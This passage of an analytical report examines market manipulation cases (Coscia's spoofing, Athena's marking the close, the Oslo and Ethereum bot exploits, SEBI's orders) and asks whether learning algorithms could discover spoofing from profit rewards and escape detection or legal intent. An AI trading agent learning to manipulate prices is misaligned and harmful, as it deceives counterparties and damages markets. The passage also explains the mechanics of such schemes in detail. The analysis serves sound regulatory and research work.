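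Coscia argued that his orders were real and that anyone could trade against them. He said he had noticed from watching the screen that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other, so he commissioned a program to create that imbalance. The Q-learning agent in the first section learns the same pattern from its rewards, whereas Coscia had to explain what he wanted to a programmer, who could later testify about it in court.

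The trading firms on the other side lost money in small amounts. A witness from Citadel described a loss of $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a witness from Teza Technologies described a loss of $10,000 in an hour. The founder of XTX Markets put its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions and the sentence in August 2017. He was the first trader convicted under the American anti-spoofing statute, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First-Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

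### Athena and the closing price

Unlike Coscia, whose large orders hardly ever traded, the New York firm Athena Capital Research moved prices with real trades. The SEC (2014), the American securities regulator, found that Athena had used an algorithm it called Gravy to mark the close in thousands of Nasdaq stocks between June and December 2009.

Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an end-of-day auction. If buy orders for the auction exceed sell orders, another trader can offer to fill the gap. Athena would place an order to sell in the auction and then buy the shares it needed in ordinary trading before the close. Gravy did much of this buying in the last two seconds, which pushed up the price Athena was about to receive.

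In an invented example, Athena has an order to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 4,000 of them early at $20.00 and the other 6,000 in the last two seconds at an average of $20.03, lifting the price to $20.05. If the auction also settles at $20.05, Athena makes $200 on the early shares and $120 on the late ones. The auction order pays for pushing the price, as the benchmark contract does in the experiments by Shearer and colleagues.

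The scheme depended on Athena's auction orders being filled, because otherwise Athena would have to hold the shares overnight. Athena added more algorithms, called Collars, to get priority over other traders, and more than 98% of its auction orders were then at least partly filled. In the final seconds, its trades made up over 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares.

Internal messages show that Athena's managers knew what the algorithm did to prices. The Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law quotes several from the SEC's order. When Gravy accounted for 25% of the accumulation, one manager wrote that the firm should always do its Gravy "with enough size", and the next day Gravy accounted for 60%. After Nasdaq sent an automated alert about suspicious trading, the chief technology officer forwarded it with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose." Another message,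 quoted by the broker Themis Trading, describes the desired buying pattern as ending in a "crescendo".

Athena paid a penalty of $1 million. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

### Two day traders and Timber Hill's program

Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, the Norwegian day traders mentioned in the section on predatory trading, worked out how somebody else's program would respond, without writing one themselves. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them, while the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), calls them only A and B.

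The broker Timber Hill ran an automated market maker in several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. After each trade with the two men, the program moved both its buying and selling prices, regardless of how many shares had changed hands. The men didn't know each other, but each noticed this by watching the quotes.

Each trader would first buy a fairly large block from the program, then make a series of small purchases, each of which raised the program's prices again. Once its buying price was high enough, he sold everything back. Sometimes the traders did the same in reverse, starting with a sale.

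In this invented example, every trade moves both of the program's prices by 0.50 kroner.

| Program's buying / selling price | Trade | Cash (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 100.00 / 101.00 | Buy 1,000 shares at 101.00 | −101,000 |
| 100.50 / 101.50, rising to 103.00 / 104.00 | Buy 10 shares six times, at 101.50 up to 104.00 | −6,165 |
| 103.50 / 104.50 | Sell 530 shares at 103.50 | +54,855 |
| 103.00 / 104.00 | Sell 530 shares at 103.00 | +54,590 |
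| | Profit | 2,280 |

Buying sixty shares in small pieces raises the price by 3 kroner, while selling more than a thousand in two pieces lowers it by only 1. This is an extreme case of the concave price impact that Tsaknaki and colleagues assumed. It corresponds to an exponent δ of 0 in their formula, where the size of a trade makes no difference to its effect on the price. Whole markets probably don't respond like this, but one firm's program did, and few other traders were active enough in these shares to interfere.

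Prosecutors charged two men with market manipulation committed between November 2007 and March 2008, one with 42 instances and the other with 30. The first man made a gross gain of 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442 kroner, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares.

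In October 2010 the Oslo district court convicted both traders of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

The majority agreed that the trades fit the definition of manipulation. They accepted that the trades gave misleading signals about supply and demand and produced an artificial price, and that the men had clearly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose. But they held that Norwegian law contains an unwritten exception for conduct that the statute's words cover but lawmakers did not mean to punish.

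The majority applied it, "under doubt", for several reasons. Expert witnesses and other market participants considered the trading acceptable. The men traded openly and gave no false information, and their trading led Timber Hill to fix the flaw. They were small traders who could do little harm to the market as a whole. A firm may also reasonably decide that an imperfect trading program is cheaper than a perfect one, and the majority was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

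The dissenting judges replied that the men had created artificial prices solely to profit from them. A human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program couldn't correct itself, so the scheme went on for months. If the men had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator.

Parts of the majority's reasoning are hard to reconcile. The judges found that the trades met the definition, saying that only a trained eye would see through them and that other traders might have been misled. But they decided not to punish the men by relying on the experts' view that other traders had not been misled, because the men usually did not buy all the shares the program offered. The acquittal is also a poor precedent for a large firm that did the same thing thousands of times a day, because the judges emphasized that the men were small traders who did little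 harm.

Two people found the flaw independently, which suggests that a learning program could have found it too. Byrd's agent needed other traders to misread its orders, but here the response was automatic, and the profit was large for a few minutes of trading.

### Bots baited on Ethereum

The program in the Norwegian case was an ordinary market maker. In *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*, the programs that lost money were themselves predators.

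Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public record of cryptocurrency transactions. New transactions wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds a block of them to the record. "Sandwich" bots search the queue for large purchases, buy just before one, and sell immediately after it pushes up the price. Most validators use software that relies on an intermediary, called a relay, to keep a block's contents secret until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it.

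In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from such bots in 12 seconds. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describe how:

1. The brothers put eight purchases in the queue as bait, timed for when their own validator would propose the next block. Bots lined up their own purchases ahead of them.
2. The validator signed the commitment with two important fields set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check these fields and revealed what was in the block.
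3. The network rejected the invalid block. The brothers then published a different one, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

The bots bought at prices that their own purchases had driven up, and the brothers sold to them, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether, Ethereum's currency.

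Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related conspiracies, including one to launder money. They argued that the brothers had lied twice, once with bait that looked like ordinary purchases and once with the false signature. One prosecutor called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch" (Raymond, *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*). The defence said it was a new but legitimate strategy in a very competitive market.

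The jurors couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports that one juror said afterwards that they had struggled to find the right legal standard. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to start as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025), but Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026.

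She ruled that the government had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the person or system that receives it. Queuing the bait transactions did not promise that they would go through, just as queuing a purchase does not mean agreeing to be sandwiched. The signature contained false information, but the relay never checked that information, so it did not affect what the relay did.

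Clarke's decision doesn't mean baiting a program is lawful on a stock exchange. The brothers faced fraud charges, not charges under an anti-manipulation statute, and Clarke described Ethereum as an environment without terms of use or the safeguards of regulated markets, according to Protos' *Code is Law*. She also said she was not ruling on whether their conduct was right, or whether it broke laws they weren't charged under. Coscia, who traded on a regulated exchange, unsuccessfully made a related argument that orders anyone could trade against can't be deceptive.

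Clarke compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's. Eisenberg was accused of taking $110 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets by inflating a price. A jury convicted him of wire fraud, but a judge overturned the conviction in May 2025.

### India's closing auction

The most recent cases are less settled. On 3 August 2026 India introduced a closing auction for shares with linked derivatives. The exchange collects orders for up to ten minutes and sets the closing price at the level where the most shares can trade. While collecting orders, it publishes an indicative price, which is where the auction would settle based on the orders received so far. On days when index options expire, the closing prices also determine what those options pay.

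On 19 August, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued its first order about the closing auction. The order concerns trading on 13 August, when options on the Sensex share index were expiring. During the auction, the index's indicative value jumped by 362 points in about two seconds, by 133 in about 12 seconds and by 405 in 28 seconds, according to IANS's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026). The index closed about 250 points, or 0.3%, above its level before the auction.

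SEBI alleges that Copthall Mauritius Investment, a JPMorgan unit, placed buy orders far above the market price in every Sensex share to raise the value of its options. The orders came to 3.17 million shares, nearly 12 times as many as the next largest participant's, and Copthall cancelled almost a third of them, according to NDTV's *Market Regulator Bans JPMorgan Unit From Trading Over Sensex Price Rigging*. SEBI puts Copthall's gain at 29.6 million rupees.

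It accuses an Indian broker, Mansi Share and Stock Broking, of pushing the index the other way. Outlook Business' *Explained* reports that Mansi allegedly placed low-priced sell orders in eight shares, which held the index down for about five minutes, then cancelled nearly all of them once it had taken profits on its options. This looks like an ordinary spoof, with the profit coming from a different market. Copthall left most of its orders in place, so the allegation against it combines spoofing and marking the close.

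These are allegations in an interim order. JPMorgan declined to comment when SEBI published it. A few days later, Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026) reported that the unit would probably ask SEBI for clarification before considering an appeal. SEBI barred both firms from the market until they handed over about 37 million rupees ($386,000) in alleged gains. *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported that SEBI had lifted the ban by 9 September. Since the order made the ban conditional on payment, lifting it doesn't imply that SEBI has withdrawn the allegations.

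The case complicates Wang's suggestion that exchanges could make spoofing rarer by matching orders at set intervals. Such an auction can still be open to fake orders if traders can see an indicative price and cancel before the end, but it may make those orders easier to catch. In *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders*, Shetty and Chakraborty quote a former SEBI board member who says that the auction puts all the relevant orders in a single window that is easier to monitor.

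SEBI took much longer over Jane Street, an American trading firm. It began investigating more than a year before July 2025, when it issued an interim order accusing the firm of manipulation. That order also concerns the link between shares and index options. Jane Street denies all the allegations, and as of August 2026 it was pursuing an appeal for access to more of SEBI's documents.

Courts also still hear spoofing cases against individuals. *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026) reported one such case in June.

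### Why learned manipulation could be missing from the record

None of these cases established that a program had learned by itself to manipulate a market. Coscia and Athena's managers knew what their programs were for. The Norwegian day traders and the Peraire-Bueno brothers devised their schemes themselves. The accusations in India concern orders and options positions, and would be much the same whether a person or a learning algorithm had chosen the orders.

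Enforcement records are a poor place to look for learned manipulation, partly because a regulator that can prove its case from orders, prices and profits doesn't need to establish where the strategy came from. A firm that settles has little reason to volunteer that information. A case of learned manipulation could therefore already be on file as an ordinary case of spoofing or marking the close.

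Where the law requires intent, prosecutors will prefer cases with good evidence of it. Against Coscia, they had a programmer who remembered the word "decoy" and a program with rules for getting out of its own large orders. A learning algorithm might leave as evidence only a profit-based reward formula and a table of numbers. An investigator who found the same trading pattern but no other evidence of intent might well pursue a different case.

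Surveillance could also miss the pattern. The exchange's witness noticed Coscia because his large and small orders had very different cancellation rates. The spoofer that Wang trained to resemble a market maker wouldn't stand out as clearly, and neither would the round trips in García Arenas's model. Victims may not complain if each loss is as small as Citadel's $480.

A firm may not know that its trading program has learned to manipulate the market. If its staff notice something odd, they can retrain the program or switch it off, and the old policy may be gone before anyone outside the firm asks about it.

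Finally, cases take years. The SEC acted against Athena almost five years after the trading it complained of, and Coscia's trial began four years after his trading. At that pace, manipulation by a program that a firm started using in 2025 might not reach a court until around 2030.

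## Market data and surveys: what can be seen in live markets

Prosecutors bring only a few cases, and they choose them partly for the evidence of intent. Exchange data cover all the trading, so researchers can use them to look for manipulation that nobody prosecuted, but the public version doesn't identify who sent each order.

### Anonymous order data

Traders respond to volume imbalance much more in some shares than in others. Cartea and colleagues report how often market orders arrived in six Nasdaq shares in April 2023, and how large they were on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of shares that traders bought and sold per second with market orders while the book was buy-heavy:

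| | Shares bought per second | Shares sold per second |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 32.7 | 7.8 |
| Amazon | 27.6 | 11.8 |
| Cisco | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Intel | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| Microsoft | 9.5 | 20.1 |
| Tesla | 20.5 | 63.8 |

Cartea and colleagues conclude that a buy-heavy book brings more buying, even after allowing for order size, but their figures contradict this for Microsoft and Tesla. When the book for those shares was buy-heavy, buy orders arrived more often than sell orders but were much smaller (21 shares against 70 in Microsoft). This is probably because a buy-heavy book often has few shares on offer at the best price, so buyers have little to take. A fake buy order in Microsoft might therefore help a spoofer sell a handful of shares quickly, but it is less likely to help her sell a large block.

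Some of these buy-heavy books may have been fake, but nobody can tell which from anonymous data. Suppose a record shows a buy order for 5,000 shares, a sale of 200 shares at the best ask, and then the cancellation of the buy order, all within a second. The trader may have spoofed if one account did all of this, but it was probably ordinary trading if the buy order and the sale came from unconnected traders.

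### Studies with account identifiers

Lee, Eom and Park could link orders to accounts in their 2013 study of the Korea Exchange. They defined spoofing by the orders alone, using fixed thresholds and the sequence of a trader's actions, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper by Timothée Fabre and Damien Challet. Most of the spoof orders were far from the best price. According to Cartea and colleagues' summary of the study, spoofing earned substantial extra profits. The spoofers tended to choose volatile, low-priced shares in small companies whose managers disclosed little.

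The Korean spoofers' profits are better evidence that spoofing makes money than the Nasdaq fill-probability test, which assumes that traders respond to a fake order as they do to a real one. The spoofers placed their orders in a live market, where other traders could respond however they liked. But a definition of spoofing based on orders alone can also cover honest traders, and the profits don't show that a program would discover the strategy by itself.

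A 2019 study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange (by a different Wang from the one who simulated spoofers) found spoofing where trading volume, volatility and prices were high. Spoofing increased volume and volatility and widened the spread. These findings match those of the study of shares on volatility but not on price, perhaps because futures and shares differ. The Canadian data that García Arenas cites showed no strong sign of wider spreads.

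The effect of spoofing on volatility is hard to measure when spoofers prefer volatile markets. If the price swings more than usual after a spoof, the spoof may have caused the swings, or the spoofer may have chosen a moment when large swings were already likely.

### How many orders could be spoofs?

Fabre and Challet used data on bitcoin and ether, priced in dollars, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The data give the time, size and price of every order but do not identify accounts. They therefore estimated, for each buy order, whether someone trying to sell would have gained by posting it as a fake, and for each sell order, whether someone trying to buy would have gained.

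The method first converts recent orders into a set of numbers. Each limit order counts towards a total with the weight

weight = size × e^(−β × age) × e^(−η × distance)

where distance is measured from the mid-price in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The researchers use three values of β and four of η. With η at 0.1, an order 5 basis points away keeps 61% of its weight, and with η at 1 it keeps less than 1%. Together, the totals describe both nearby and distant orders. With similar totals for market orders and the spread, this makes 31 inputs.

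A small neural network uses these inputs to forecast a probability distribution for the price change over the next second. The researchers then consider a trader who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin at the best ask and could also place a fake buy order. If her sell order doesn't fill within a second, she sells at the market price and pays a fee of 0.05%. If the fake buy order fills, she has to sell what it bought and pay the same fee. The researchers calculate her expected cost with and without the fake order, and call a buy order suspicious if it would have lowered that cost.

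Missing the $100 sale costs the trader 5 cents in fees. The average large suspicious order was for $25,291, and an accidental fill on a fake order of that size would cost her $12.65. Ignoring the spread and price changes, the spoof can pay only if the chance of an accidental fill is below about 0.4%.

Fabre and Challet applied this test to 88.3 million orders from four days. They found that 31% of the 8.6 million large orders, which they defined as at least $4,500, could have been used to spoof the market profitably.

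| Large orders | Average size | Average distance | Average price move in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | $25,291 | 7.45 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
| Normal | $15,980 | 4.06 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

The price move is positive if the price rose after a buy order or fell after a sell order.

The 31% comes to about 2.7 million orders, or nearly eight every second, and many of them were probably honest, so it is not an estimate of how common spoofing is. The test scores an order as soon as it arrives and ignores whether the trader later cancelled it or traded on the other side. An order from someone who really wanted to buy $25,000 of bitcoin slightly below the market price would get the same score as a spoofer's.

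The percentage also depends on the assumed sale of $100. The researchers had to choose an amount because they can't see the real order that a fake one is meant to help. A spoofer with more to sell would gain more from the same fake order, so assuming a larger sale would make more orders count as suspicious.

Almost none of the suspicious orders were at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as strong evidence that spoofers rarely post there, and as a challenge to models like García Arenas's, in which the large order joins the queue at the best price. Their argument is partly circular, because their test gives lower suspicion scores to orders that are likely to trade, so it would seldom label an order at the best price suspicious even if a spoofer had posted it. The Korean study supports their view better because it started from what accounts did. Manipulation also appeared in García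 Arenas's simulations with three price levels, so the objection may apply more to where an algorithm posts its fake orders than to whether it posts them.

Researchers disagree about how much distant orders matter. Fabre and Challet discuss work by Tao and colleagues (2022), who found that orders further from the best price can have more influence than closer ones. In Fabre and Challet's own data, influence shrinks with distance, but they averaged only ten observations for each combination of size and distance. They also date the data to December 2022 in one part of the paper and December 2024 in another.

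Their most suggestive evidence comes from individual episodes. Suspicious orders often arrived in rapid clusters with similar round-number sizes, which suggests a single sender, and were followed by trades on the other side of the book. Many of the clusters looked like layering. But the researchers chose these episodes as illustrations, and they acknowledge that market makers also post at several price levels at once.

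The network's forecasts gave much stronger statistical evidence that bitcoin orders affect the price of ether than for the reverse. A spoofer might therefore post fake orders in bitcoin and profit in ether. Fabre and Challet did not search for such cases because they could not link orders in the two markets to the same trader.

### Trading around large orders

Predation on a large order is harder to recognise than a spoof, even with account identifiers, because it can happen without any cancelled orders. A researcher also has to know which small trades belong to the same large order, and often only the fund and its broker know that.

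In an invented example, a fund sells 12,000 shares in equal slices over an hour, and fast traders start selling too. The price falls steadily by 10 cents, compared with 6 cents during similar orders that the fast traders leave alone. The fund gets about 2 cents less per share on average, or $240 in total. That loss is the same whether the fast traders preyed on the fund or guessed that a fund selling so much had bad news about the company, which would be an ordinary inference from public trades.

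The price after a fall gives some indication of whether predatory trading or real news caused it. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predator buys back and the price partly recovers, whereas a price that fell because of real news should stay down. But a fund can sell for both reasons at once, and fast traders can profit from both.

The comparison between the two groups of orders may also mislead. If bad news was already spreading, the fund would have got a poor price even without fast traders, and the same news may have attracted them. A stronger test would compare similar large orders before and after an outside change, such as a new fee that drives some fast traders away. Even if large orders then got better prices, the traders who left may not have been predators, because an informed seller also gets a better price when fewer people can work out what she knows.

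### What firms tell regulators

Asking firms what programs they use avoids the problem of anonymity, but the question has to cover how they use machine learning, because firms with very different programs could all truthfully say they use it. One firm may use machine learning only to forecast prices and let rules written by a person choose the orders. Someone else might deliberately distort the forecasts, but the program can't discover spoofing by trial and error. Another firm may use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses its own orders, and that program could discover spoofing this way.

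A 2023 survey by the Dutch regulator found that trading firms rely on volume imbalance. Cartea and colleagues note that the regulator was also concerned that algorithms could learn to manipulate markets. There seems to be no public count of the firms that use reinforcement learning in live trading.

British officials have described AI use in more general terms. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) says the evidence suggests that financial firms have not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI was reshaping finance quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026), trading firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though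 this could change fast.

These statements don't rule out learned manipulation. Q-learning is decades old and needs only a table of numbers, so a firm could use it in trading without anyone describing it as advanced AI.

Officials' warnings are about what such programs might do. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) considers how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

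Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech to a quantitative finance workshop, listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Principals and Agents". He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Five days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, but neither warning is evidence that a program has done any of these things.

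CNA also reports that 87% of the people surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks, complex financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow. The survey measures concern about AI, so it can't show how many trading programs learn from their own profits.

### The attribution problem

Even complete order records with every trader's name would not show whether a program had learned to manipulate the market or been written to do so. Suppose one firm's programmer writes a spoofing rule, and another firm's reinforcement learner, trained only to maximize profit, arrives at the same rule. The exchange receives identical messages from both. Account identifiers can help distinguish the two firms from an honest trader who occasionally changes her mind, because the firms' orders follow a regular pattern, but they can't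 show which firm's program learned the rule.

Whether a trader's orders change gradually or suddenly does not by itself show if a program learned to spoof or a person wrote the rule. A program that learns while trading would probably make many seemingly random attempts before settling into a pattern, but people also adjust their strategies gradually. A spoofing rule written by a person could start working on its first day, and so could a policy that a program learned in a simulator before trading on the exchange.

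The evidence about a strategy's origin is inside the firm:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Program code and the list of available actions | Whether somebody built in a spoof as a ready-made action |
| Every version of the reward formula | Whether the firm rewarded profit alone, or also rewarded or penalized particular orders |
| Training data, or the simulator with its settings and random numbers | Whether the same pattern appears when an investigator trains the program again |
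| Copies of the policy saved during training | When the pattern first appeared |
| Inputs, value estimates and orders for each live decision | Whether the program did better when its large orders went unfilled |
| Account identifiers across markets | Whether the firm profited from a related position elsewhere |
| Test reports, surveillance alerts and staff messages | Who knew about the pattern, and when |

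An investigator could also use the simulator to retrain the program among traders who ignore volume imbalance and see whether the large orders disappear. They would need to repeat the training several times, because a program can learn different strategies from different random numbers.

The records could still show a mixture of learning and human choice. Suppose a firm trains 50 versions of a program and puts the most profitable one into live trading, and that version has learned to spoof, though nobody wrote that strategy. If the firm's staff compared only profits, they may have chosen that version because of what spoofing earned, without knowing that it spoofed.

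## United States law: proving intent when the strategy was learned

United States manipulation law applies to people and companies, and most of it requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. A programmer who writes a spoofing strategy has one, but if a program learns the same strategy by trial and error, perhaps nobody does. Two firms can therefore send identical orders and be in very different legal positions. When the strategy was learned, the outcome depends on what people at the firm wanted, knew or ignored, and on how much of this the particular law requires.

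### The state of mind each rule requires

In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, Scopino (2016) distinguishes five levels of fault. He was a lawyer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, but wrote in a personal capacity. Suppose a trading program disrupts the last minutes of a session. Under strict liability, the firm is responsible even if nobody could have foreseen the disruption. The firm is negligent if a reasonably careful firm would have prevented the disruption, and reckless if the danger was so obvious that someone must have been aware of it. A person acted with intent if they sent the orders deliberately, and with specific intent if they sent them to disrupt the market.

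| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Bidding or offering on a futures or swaps venue | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
| Commodity Exchange Act, closing-period ban | Disrupting orderly trading while the venue sets a settlement price | Intent or recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Using a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness |
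| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that moves a security's price or makes it look actively traded | The purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | Using a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with securities | Intent to deceive, though courts generally also accept severe recklessness |
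| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property by deception, using electronic communications | Intent to defraud |

Criminal cases are harder to win because prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. For most of these offences, they must also show that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully.

The applicable rule depends partly on the market. The spoofing ban covers futures and swaps venues, but Byrd's agent traded shares, so a real firm that ran it would face the Securities Exchange Act and the wire fraud statute instead. Section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act suits a case against a spoofer, who needs other people to trade, but is a poor fit for the benchmark agent, which profits from the price whether or not others trade in response.

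The statutory ban defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Under the CFTC's guidance on the statute, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), spoofing requires more than recklessness, so accidental or negligent conduct does not qualify. A single order can be spoofing if the trader intended to cancel it before execution. A partly filled order can also be spoofing, because the trader may have meant to cancel all of it and been too slow.

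The CFTC refused industry requests to require intent to manipulate for the closing-period ban. It uses the usual definition of recklessness, which is conduct so far from ordinary care that it is "very difficult to believe" the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm that overlooks a bug for an afternoon is probably only negligent, but one that ignores alerts about its closing trades for a month may well be reckless. Federal courts word the standard for securities fraud differently. The Seventh Circuit has accepted a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known of it, while the Ninth Circuit looks at what the defendant actually had in mind.

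The same statute contains one strict-liability rule, which prohibits buying above the best offer or selling below the best bid. It is of little use against a trading algorithm because the CFTC does not apply it where the venue automatically matches orders at the best price.

### How courts infer intent

Courts usually have to infer intent from circumstantial evidence. In Coscia's appeal, the only dispute on the spoofing charge was whether he intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them. The Seventh Circuit relied on the fill rates, the programmer's testimony about decoys and the program's three conditions for cancelling. It accepted that no single item proved spoofing but held that together they were ample evidence.

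Coscia compared his orders to ordinary ones that also cancel themselves, such as fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless they can trade in full at once. The court replied that the sender of such an order wants it to trade if the condition is met, whereas Coscia's program was built to prevent his large orders from trading. The court also distinguished the earlier *United States v. Radley* on similar grounds. The propane traders in that case had bid high but were willing and able to honour every bid, so the bids misled nobody.

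In August 2025, the same court upheld the convictions of three precious-metals traders in another spoofing case, *United States v. Michael Nowak* (Kirsch, 2025). Two of them, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, had worked together at JPMorgan. The traders entered their orders by hand, but their fill rates look much like those of Coscia's program.

| | Genuine or small orders filled | Spoof or large orders filled | Ratio |
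|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% | 445 |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% | 440 |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% | 410 |

The figures for Smith and Nowak aren't strictly comparable with Coscia's because they cover contracts in 100 selected episodes, but an expert witness found the same pattern in the pair's wider trading. Three former colleagues also testified that they had seen Smith spoof, and two of them said the same of Nowak. One of the two, Christian Trunz, recalled Smith throwing his glasses at the screen when a spoof order traded. Trunz also said that before a compliance review, Nowak had coached him to remember that they had intended to trade every order.

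The third trader, Christopher Jordan, admitted spoofing but told the FBI that he hadn't thought it was wrong. The trial judge told the jury that acting "knowingly" did not require knowing that the conduct broke federal law, and the convictions stood. A firm therefore gains little by showing that its staff thought a learned strategy was legal, and has to show instead that they didn't know what the program was doing or didn't intend it.

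A learned policy could easily produce fill rates like those in the table, but they would be weaker evidence of intent. Smith chose each of his orders, and Coscia asked for his program's design, so the pattern in the orders was some evidence of what each man wanted. If nobody chose the pattern, it is evidence only of what the program does.

Starkweather and Nelken foresaw the difficulty of proving intent when a strategy was learned in *Artificial Intent* (2019). Coscia gave his programmer "if this, then that" instructions, which can be read in the code. Even the people who built a neural network may be unable to tell from its weights why it placed an order. The test on value estimates suggested by García Arenas's thesis would help, but prosecutors would still have to connect the learned policy to a person.

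### Real trades made for a bad purpose

The benchmark agent's orders are meant to be executed, so the spoofing ban doesn't apply to them. Lawyers disagree about whether trades like these, which look legitimate, can be manipulative solely because of their purpose.

Millar and Pantano, who both defend firms against regulators, argue in *Open Market Manipulation* that intent alone can't make a trade manipulative. In their view, a trader who places an order communicates only a willingness to trade a stated quantity at a stated price. If that willingness is real, the order deceives nobody, whatever the trader hopes to gain. They say trades break the law only if they control the price or make it artificial, and accept that many large orders at the close might do so. Without such a limit, they argue, regulators would be policing thoughts.

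Regulators have taken a much wider view. According to Millar and Pantano, the federal energy regulator has said that a lawful trade and an unlawful one may differ only in the trader's purpose. The CFTC made a similar argument against Donald Wilson and his firm DRW, whose bids during a 15-minute window affected the settlement price of a contract they held. It argued that intent to affect that price was enough to prove the price artificial. The court said this had "no basis in law or logic".

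A later criminal case went the other way. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips*, a hedge fund held an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand before the option expired. About a week before expiry, the fund's manager, Neil Phillips, told a banker in Singapore to keep selling dollars for rand until the rate dropped below 12.50. The banker did, and the option paid out. The trades were real, and prosecutors argued that Phillips made them to deceive the other party to the option into paying.

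The Second Circuit upheld Phillips's conviction for commodities fraud. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That is not a ruling on the merits, so Lambert (2026), in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, goes too far in reading it as full backing for the decision. Phillips's lawyers, Hecker Fink (2026), had asked the Court whether the statute excludes the trades he made and whether it reaches a foreign fund's option, but they had not asked about purpose. According to a commentary on Casemine, the standard of intent under Rule 180.1 was one of the six issues before the Second Circuit.

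The Phillips case makes it harder to argue that real trades are legally safe, but it is of limited help with a learned strategy because Phillips named the price he wanted and told someone to trade until he got it. An ordinary buyer of rand would not have wanted the rand to become more expensive. A program trained on the combined profit of a currency position and an option might trade the same way without such an instruction.

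If purpose is what makes a real trade manipulative, a firm where nobody had a manipulative purpose has a strong defence. Millar and Pantano's test wouldn't remove that defence, because the regulator would still have to prove state of mind, as well as an artificial price. Their disagreement with regulators therefore matters mainly once someone at the firm knows what the program is doing.

The fact that the exchange accepted every order is also unlikely to be a sufficient defense. Avraham Eisenberg argued that the platform Mango Markets allowed what he did. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that this argument did not help him with his trades on other platforms, which the court judged by their effect on the broader market. Like Eisenberg, the benchmark agent moves a price in one market to profit in another.

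### Two agents, and what the firm knew

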